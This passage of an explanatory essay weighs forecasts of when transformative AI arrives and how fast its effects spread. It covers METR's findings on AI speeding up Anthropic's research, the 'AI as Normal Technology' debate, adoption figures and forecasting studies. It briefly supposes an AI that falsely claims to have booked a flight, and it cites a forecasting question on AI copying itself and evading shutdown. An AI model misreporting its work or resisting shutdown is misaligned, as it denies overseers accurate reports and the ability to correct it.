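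Erdil expects growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's annualised revenue had been rising by about $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. In Erdil's preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He says the exact figure matters little, because any reasonable slowdown extends the timeline from eight years to decades.

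Someone who expects transformative AI soon would answer that AI will automate its own research before growth has time to slow. Erdil doubts this because a researcher's job is full of messy details that have little to do with writing code, so automating it may not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Many of the important improvements in AI only work in very large systems, so a company cannot find them by experimenting on small ones.

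His remaining argument rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers are often bad at tasks people find easy. Evolution has had a long time to make the human brain efficient at these tasks. By Erdil's figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research OpenAI's Deep Research does. As AI moves on to tasks that brains do well, its advantage in speed and cost should shrink. Erdil concludes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces.

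Erdil uses this to check his date. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, and in 20 years the world is spending $10 trillion a year on computing power for AI, data centres would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains together. Erdil calls $10 trillion an enormous investment and is unsure whether AI will use computing power more or less efficiently than brains do, so he treats the result as a reasonable default.

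The argument depends on growth slowing before AI has automated most remote work, but AI companies' revenue growth has recently sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In the first part of 2026, its annualised growth was eightfold.

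Some of that increase comes from the mix of companies. Todd notes that Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company speeds up. Erdil could also reply that internet companies grew quickly for a decade before they slowed. But his position requires the slowdown to come soon. By his figures, the world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, and that spending would have to double between seven and eight times to reach $20 trillion. At eightfold growth a year, it would double three times annually. Nvidia's sales may grow more slowly than AI companies' revenue, but the recent figures are still evidence against an early slowdown.

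### Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI can speed up research without making progress keep accelerating. In a hypothetical example, a company takes 12 months to double the ability of its AI, and each doubling makes its research twice as fast. Each further doubling also takes more work, because the company has already used the easiest ideas. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next one takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the next one takes 15 months and the one after that almost 19. AI does more and more of the research in both cases, but progress keeps accelerating only in the first.

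METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on this question. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI but cautioned that the figure was uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But in a passage Zvi quotes, METR said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

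METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training a model. The speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, which is an early stage of the process Kokotajlo describes.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, worked out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Cotra points out that if the growth in computing power has not changed, better methods have to account for the whole speed-up. If each source used to supply half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.

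Progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour (three squared). Other assumptions give a range of about four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as progress speeds up, so she settles on very roughly ten times as much labour, as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passed outside the company.

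Her estimate is close to those of Anthropic's own staff. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls and interviews, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model.

There are good reasons to doubt such a high number. In a wider survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, which METR suspects is because they know from past studies how easily people overestimate AI's help. Another estimate is based on Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if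 each line of code is as useful as before, but others at METR disagree with him.

Cotra's number also depends heavily on METR's estimate that progress has doubled. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives methods improving 1.8 times as fast and researchers becoming about three times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A threefold gain would still be remarkable, but it would leave AI further from replacing the researchers.

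The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding can be consistent with METR's, because training is only one of the things a company spends money on.

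Anthropic treats recursive self-improvement as a present concern. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra says Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

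The most aggressive forecasts assume that the speed-up will compound. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that its AI would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of the year. Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Both projections hold only if AI's help keeps growing faster than the remaining problems get harder, and one year of faster progress is too short to show that it will.

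Someone who shares Erdil's view should still adjust it in light of the evidence. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubled. He admitted that his arguments against this were "not very strong", and said the chance would be about 50% if they failed. His 10% therefore implies roughly a 20% chance that the arguments fail. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's methods are improving two or three times as fast as before. That is well short of tenfold, but it is more help from AI than someone would expect if automating research were nearly as hard as automating all remote work.

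The same evidence supports the early steps of Kokotajlo's argument but leaves the last one open. Ord doubts the last step because AI research involves spotting conceptual problems and inventing new kinds of system as well as coding. He adds that even AI that could do all of this might run into rising complexity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main bottlenecks to be in building and deploying AI in the real world, outside the research process.

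## AI as normal technology

Most of the forecasters discussed so far disagree about when AI will be able to do what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on what happens afterwards. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because people and organisations change slowly however good a technology gets.

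### A claim about causes

Unlike Erdil, who forecasts a late date, Narayanan and Kapoor don't give one. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They explain why in a guide to the essay, published in September 2025 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Their thesis is mainly about how AI causes change. They argue that a new capability helps or harms people only once someone deploys it, and that many slow steps separate the capability from its effects on society.

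Suppose a capability takes four years to develop and 25 years to spread. If AI research doubles in speed, the whole process takes 27 years instead of 29. If spreading takes only two years, the same speed-up cuts the total from six years to four. Two people who disagree about how long capabilities take to spread could therefore agree on every fact about AI research and still react very differently to news that it was getting faster.

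Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. This puzzled the authors, because the essay predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Some readers seemed to think that "normal technology" meant AI progress would stall. The authors think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect whether people agree with them.

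Other readers take "normal" to mean unimportant, although the essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. A year later, Thompson (2026) pointed out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the authors never called AI boring. The misreading comes partly from the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the view seems to allow for AI that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, which few people would call normal. The authors concede that "AI as Technology" would be a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to distinguish their view from the belief that AI is an exception to the usual patterns.

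Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI's effects are predictable. AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users' mental health surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people expected has not materialised. Their guide gives the example of a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo about what 2026 would look like. His predictions about the technology proved remarkably accurate, but he later conceded that his predictions about its social effects had mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

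Narayanan and Kapoor warn against seeking a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. The two views make different assumptions about causes, so a blend of them may contradict itself. A minister can still think one view 60% likely and the other 40% likely, and prepare for both without blending them.

### The four stages and what slows them down

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a new method to its full effects into four stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides of the same title for a World Bank conference.

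| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may not be reliable | Studies of how much the product helps people |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
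| Adaptation | Software made to order for each user | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic indicators |

Crowding slows the first stage because researchers in a crowded field can publish more and more papers without replacing its central ideas. For example, AI researchers spent decades neglecting neural networks, the basis of today's systems.

At the second stage, a company has to turn a model into something people can rely on. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that the easier a skill is to test, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

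Users then have to discover what a product is good for. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that about a year after OpenAI first released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. The models were available to people who could have benefited from them, but few had changed their habits.

Adaptation usually takes longest. Steam had required one big central engine, and factories gained little from switching to electricity until owners realised that it could power many small machines, each placed where the work needed it. A short summary of the debate, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, dates the first electric motors to the 1880s and the productivity gains to the 1920s. Some organisations take even longer to adapt. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century,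 even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

A tool for predicting sepsis shows how the stages fit together. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, and doctors can treat it better if they catch it early. Epic, which sells electronic health records, built the tool with an existing method. According to Mayo Clinic Platform, the method was a type of regression, and Epic had tested the tool on more than 400,000 patients in three health systems.

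Hospitals adopted the sepsis tool quickly at first. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* counts 170 hospitals and care providers that had introduced it since 2017, and the US regulator did not have to review it first. University of Michigan researchers then tested it on their own hospital's patients and estimated that it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to Stanford's *Flying in the Dark*. It also raised many false alarms, about 30 for every real case at one health system.

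That health system made the tool useful by changing how people worked. According to Bjarnason's *AI in healthcare*, it stopped using the tool as Epic had intended and set up a dedicated team to watch the alerts and warn colleagues on the wards. Epic later reworked the algorithm. Five years after the failure, STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reported that start-ups were still testing rival models.

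The case supports the paper's claim that each stage depends on the others. Epic could not have found the faults by testing the tool for longer on the same data, because they appeared only when other hospitals used it. Self-driving cars also improved through cautious trials on real roads, which took more than two decades. By contrast, the game-playing system AlphaZero could practise against itself, and Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that it needed only three hours to become better at chess than any human in history. The sepsis tool fits less well with the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* that safety concerns will slow adoption where mistakes are costly, because many hospitals adopted the tool before anyone had shown that it worked.

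### Self-improvement and the planning horizon

Recursive self-improvement is central to *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely mention it in their essay. Their guide explains that this is because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. A better model does not change who is liable when a patient dies, and it cannot learn a company's unwritten habits before the company gives it access. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same argument and adds court cases, old computer systems and political opposition as obstacles.

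Narayanan has become more cautious about claiming that recursive self-improvement would follow the usual patterns. In 2025 he told O'Reilly that it would be no exception. A footnote in the guide then acknowledged that the thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In a later AI as Normal Technology talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which he said recursive self-improvement might cause. He still holds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

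This matters more now than it did in 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor thought that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR has since attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. People remain in charge of the research there, but that view has become hard to defend. The speed-up weakens their main claim less, because faster research at one AI company is not evidence that hospitals or ministries can change any faster.

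"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that planning beyond a certain point is futile. It describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's, and its authors say they don't know what comes after that. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They expect to be better able to look further ahead once the world they describe has arrived.

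"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't specify how far away the horizon is. Critics at the AI Futures Project suggested 50 to 100 years, roughly the time between industrialisation and electrification, but stressed that this was only a guess. The argument also relies on change being gradual. If AI could go from today's abilities to far greater ones in a few years, people would not have time to wait until they could see further ahead, so anyone planning for late arrival faces the question of whether to prepare anyway.

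### Scott Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues set out the main objections in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate how fast AI spreads, are wrong about the limits on how fast it can learn, and dismiss superintelligence for bad reasons.

**Fast diffusion.** Alexander argues that the sepsis tool belongs to an earlier kind of AI, which a hospital had to buy, install and train its staff to use, whereas a doctor can just open ChatGPT. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used it for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He also doubts that people are as careful as the essay assumes. Just before he and his colleagues started writing, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an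 update, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment is not diffusion, which depends on how often people use AI and what they use it for. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

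The two figures for doctors, 76% and 12%, are so far apart that quoting either without the question that was asked could mislead. Alexander establishes that a profession can start using AI without waiting for its institutions, but he doesn't show that hospitals have reorganised around it, the stage that took factories about 40 years.

His best argument is that the adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so the usual obstacles to adoption hardly slow them down. METR's findings at Anthropic support this. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis, so they have no answer to the military part of the objection.

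"AI as Normal Technology" treats the two decades spent developing self-driving cars as evidence that AI learns slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, with far less practice than a machine needs, and he sees no reason AI couldn't eventually learn as efficiently as people, or more so.

A reader of his post who had taught adults to ride motorcycles wasn't convinced. Riders turn the handlebars left to go right without being taught to or knowing that they do it. The reader suggested that people may be born with much of the skill. If so, AI would have to acquire what the teenager already has.

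Even if Alexander is right, he has answered only half of the argument. A more efficient learner needs fewer examples, but some examples take a fixed time to produce. Finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about economic policy, where societies are reluctant to allow experiments on people. Alexander suggests that AI could learn a good deal about society from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT every day. AI may learn what people want and believe this way, but those conversations would not replace a drug trial.

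**Superintelligence.** The essay argues that intelligence is not well defined, at least when comparing different species, and cannot be measured on a single scale. The authors think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is the more useful idea. Modern people have far more power than their distant ancestors, though their genes are almost the same.

In his answer, Alexander borrows from a satirical paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It is unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is certainly larger than both. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were cleverer than a tree shrew. Alexander is right that a blurred boundary doesn't make the clear cases meaningless, and Ord makes the same point when he compares AGI with a cloud.

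Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled teams are already close to the best that anyone could do, because so much of the outcome depends on chance. Alexander sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. He points out that forecasters have kept getting better since the 1980s, and that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts.

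"AI as Normal Technology" replies that this assumes what the paper rejects. It defines human ability as what people can do with their tools, including AI, rather than what evolution gave them. Forecasting methods have improved, and the paper predicts further improvement, but it doesn't accept that enormous computing power gives AI the advantage in forecasting that it has in chess.

This clears up a misunderstanding but doesn't show who is right, and it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human side of the comparison can use better AI, a forecasting team would still count as human even if AI did most of its work. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought the two sides would keep talking past each other. They have since written a joint statement with his colleagues on what they agree about.

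Neither side's case depends entirely on superintelligence. Second Thoughts notes that AI no smarter than people could have a large effect if companies ran millions of copies at high speed. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about organisations, even a superintelligent model would be held back by how slowly hospitals, for example, change their procedures, unless it could persuade them to move faster, as Alexander expects it could.

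### What the adoption figures show

Figures on how quickly people tried AI favour Alexander. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. By May 2026, 62% of people in the United States said they used generative AI at work or in their personal lives, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

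Narayanan and Kapoor object that ChatGPT's user count after two months mostly reflects curious people trying something new. They say ChatGPT then took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Popular charts also compare ChatGPT with Instagram and Facebook, which are of little use until a person's friends have joined.

Figures on AI use support those who expect slow change, though the best-known figures are now old. A study found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If hours of use have grown at the same rate as the number of users since then, AI would still assist with less than 6% of working hours. Hours of use may have grown faster, since people who already use AI can find more uses for it.

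Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals have. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau. In the survey, 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026, three years after ChatGPT came out. Firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months.

In the survey, large firms use AI more than small ones, so the 18% of firms that use it employ 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% use AI. But 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales, which leaves only about 8% of all firms using it more widely (43% of 18%). A firm that uses AI in one department has reached early adoption, but it probably hasn't yet adapted to it the way factories eventually adapted to electricity.

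The IMF (2025) also describes AI's contribution to productivity so far as modest. It thinks firms will need new kinds of organisation to benefit fully, as they did with steam and electricity. But judging by the spread of computers and the internet, it expects the gains to arrive sooner than they did with earlier technologies of this kind. If this is right, Narayanan and Kapoor are correct about why the gains are delayed but may overestimate how long the delay will last.

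Radiology shows that heavy use of AI need not replace workers. In 2016, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and Prospect reports that the clinic has hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton's prediction. The hiring is evidence against the idea that jobs disappear once AI can do their central task, but it is weaker evidence that diffusion is slow, because the clinic adopted AI enthusiastically.

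On balance, the figures support Alexander on how quickly people start using AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how slowly organisations change as a result. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue is the best evidence that use is becoming more intensive as well as more widespread. But all these figures describe AI that still needs people to fit it into their work. Alexander expects future AI to do much of this itself, as a new employee does, and figures from 2026 cannot show whether he is right.

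### Two questions instead of one

A single list of dates conflates when AI will have the capability with how long its effects will take to follow. The economist Tyler Cowen expects the capability to arrive soon and the effects to follow slowly. So does the trading firm Citadel Securities. In an analysis discussed in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), the firm argues that AI may improve itself without companies adopting it any faster.

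| When the capability exists | Effects follow within about ten years | Effects take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Within about five years | Kokotajlo | Cowen, Citadel Securities, Narayanan and Kapoor |
| In five to fifteen years | Patel, Greenblatt, Barnett, Ord (for some jobs) | Ord (for other jobs), Narayanan and Kapoor |
| In more than fifteen years | Erdil | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Some of these placements are approximate. Cowen and Citadel Securities give no date for a particular capability, so their row is a guess based on how fast they think AI is improving. Ord is in both columns because he thinks AI might need anything from six months to 20 years of experience, depending on the job. Erdil is in the left-hand column because he expected economic growth to exceed 5% a year only about five years after AI could do any remote job. Amodei and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are missing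 because they gave dates only for capabilities. Amodei's dates would put him in the top row, and the panel's would put it in the bottom row.

Narayanan and Kapoor appear in every row because their claim doesn't depend on when the capability arrives. For the same reason, people in different parts of the table can name the same year. Suppose one adviser expects very capable AI in 2030 and thinks its effects will take 20 years, while another expects it in 2045 and thinks they will take five. Both tell the minister of labour that AI will transform work by 2050, so for her purposes they nearly agree. The minister of defence should be more worried by the first adviser, who thinks very capable AI will exist for two decades before most workplaces have adapted to it.

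## Observations that tell the positions apart

In November 2025 Asterisk published the joint statement about the next few years by the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams. It grew out of a two-day workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted in July. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, went to the workshop with Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini to look for near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. They found none, which surprised all three. Carlini then drafted the statement, and the others rewrote it until it reflected their views.

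### What both sides expect by 2029

The authors agreed that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might outscore the best human experts on every benchmark that the leading companies were then reporting, yet still not be dependable. None would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but an AI might get lost on the website, book nothing and then claim to have booked the flight.

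They expected early 2029 to look much like 2025. People would still do most jobs, AI would not be able to discover new science on its own, and strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, would probably not exist. The *AI 2027* team, whose median forecasts for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, only narrowly accepted that last prediction.

They disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards. The *AI 2027* side thought AI would probably overcome its unreliability within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this would take much longer, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also doubted that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. Both sides agreed that if strong AGI did arrive and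 come into use within a decade, the normal technology view would have failed.

The two sides expect a similar 2027 because they agree about what happens while AI can do only part of a job. If AI automates some of AI research, people still have to do the rest, and the research can go only as fast as they do. In *AI 2027*, the dramatic acceleration comes when AI can do all of it. A reader of the statement asked about a world in which AI does 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research but people still supply the important ideas. *AI 2027* could treat that as a stage on the way to full automation, while Narayanan and Kapoor could expect it to last.

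The next year or two probably won't settle the argument, because two forecasters can disagree completely about 2040 and still make nearly the same predictions for 2027.

### How far a result should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives how much a result should change someone's confidence in one view over another. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the result was under the first view than under the second. Someone who thinks two views equally likely has odds of 1 to 1. If she then sees a result twice as likely under the first view, her odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67% for that view. If she had started at 10%, the same result would raise her only to 18%.

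She would need five independent results like this to move from 50% to above 95%. Five benchmark records set by one new model are closer to a single result.

By the same rule, an uneventful year should change someone's confidence only a little. In the forecast that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI would match top experts by 2028, and so a 73% chance that it wouldn't. Suppose someone thinks this forecast and the view that arrival by 2028 is impossible are equally likely to be right. If 2028 ends without such AI, her confidence in Kokotajlo's forecast should fall from 50% to 42%. An uneventful 2027 should lower it by less.

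A surprising result can distinguish the positions more clearly. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should have moved to 79% in favour of the specialists. But this calculation compares only the views included in it. Both groups thought the result very unlikely, so it was also a reason to look for a third view that expected faster progress than either.

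The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on 38 short-run questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. Specialists' short-run accuracy is therefore little reason to give more weight to their views on those risks.

### How much the best short-run questions explained

In April and May 2023, the same institute ran a study to find out which short-run questions would bring two opposed groups closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100. By the end, the median worried participant gave this a 20% chance and the median sceptic 0.12%.

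Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90% and the median worried participant at 88%. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

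Participants from opposite sides met in pairs for video calls every two weeks. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. For the most promising questions, each participant estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how they would view the risk of catastrophe if it were. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much they should expect each answer to narrow the gap between the two sides.

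The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

That is surprisingly little, given how differently the two groups answered this question. The median worried participant put the chance of a yes at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would become 96% confident in the worried group after a yes, or 57% confident in the sceptics after a no. But even after a yes, the groups would remain far apart on the chance of catastrophe, with the median sceptic at 1% and the worried group at 25%.

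Part of the reason is that a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that when people disagree this much, there is probably no single question whose answer would bring their views together, because if there were one, they would already disagree less.

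Some popular topics hardly mattered. US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year until 2030 would not have changed the median view in either group. AI solving novel mathematics problems would have changed both only slightly, and the sceptics thought it more likely than the worried group did (20% against 10%). Whether superforecasters became more worried would have moved the sceptics most. Whether well-known AI alignment researchers became less worried would have moved the worried group most, but would not have moved the median sceptic at all.

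The 5% figure is rough because the study had only 22 participants and some of their estimates were unstable. When the worried group had ten minutes to think, its median member said that two increasingly deadly incidents caused by AI would make catastrophe by 2100 more likely. With about an hour, the median member said they would make it less likely, and individual answers varied widely. The study was also about catastrophe, so short-run evidence might close a different share of a gap between two timelines. The result is still a good reason to doubt that one well-chosen test will end the argument.

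### The predictions against the events of 2026

**Benchmarks.** The joint statement said AI might master even ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles that players must work out without instructions. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, and 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage information.

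This progress was extremely fast, but it barely helps to choose between the two sides, because both had said it could happen by 2028. It counts against people who predict late dates because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. Others predict late dates because they think benchmarks reveal little about how close AI is to human-level ability, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out. Epoch AI considers this an important difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company Erdil and Barnett helped found.

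In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The result weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can do. It doesn't refute their prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests, because someone who gives money to a cause may be glad to have done so. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to persuade people to do something they had good reason to regret, which would be hard to justify ethically. Without such a test, the prediction would be hard to refute even if it were false.

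Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction, about forecasting events such as elections, is easier to test because AI systems can compete against people in tournaments such as the Metaculus Cup. But an AI that beat every individual would not refute the prediction, because AI as Normal Technology made it about trained people, particularly teams, who could use simple software. In the 2022 tournament, the median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. A fair test would therefore compare the AI's forecasts with a team's combined forecasts, over enough questions to rule out luck.

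**New science.** Both sides expected that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many came with proofs that a computer can check, and that OpenAI warned the others might contain errors.

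Whether this breaks the prediction depends on what counts as science and as working independently, which the joint statement does not define. Mathematics may not count as science, since a proof needs no laboratory. A model that proves what people ask it to prove may not be working independently, and Ord's doubt was about whether AI can tell which questions are worth asking. If the prediction fails two years early, both sides will have been wrong, but the failure would be worse for Narayanan and Kapoor because the *AI 2027* side had only just agreed to the prediction.

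**The pace of *AI 2027*.** In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true but gives people specific claims to examine. The detail also lets people grade the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and judged most of their other predictions to be on schedule.

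The 65% depends on how they combined the results. They averaged across categories of prediction, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On the length of coding tasks, progress was slightly ahead of the scenario when they compared it with what their original model implied, but only two-thirds as fast when they compared it with the graph they had published, which contained an error.

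The scenario's least accurate forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. It had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Flaws in the test may explain part of the gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 138 problems were 27.6% of the whole set, so at least 16% of the set was faulty, and even a perfect programmer might have scored below 85%.

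OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. One wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her predictions had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. These errors are the opposite of what we would expect if AI were getting better at tests but no more useful to customers.

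In the scenario, the leading company reaches annualised revenue of $55 billion in 2026. Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic had passed that level by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). A commenter on Second Thoughts, who apparently co-wrote the scenario, said that revenue was further ahead than when they had graded it. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but not whether they have reorganised their work around it.

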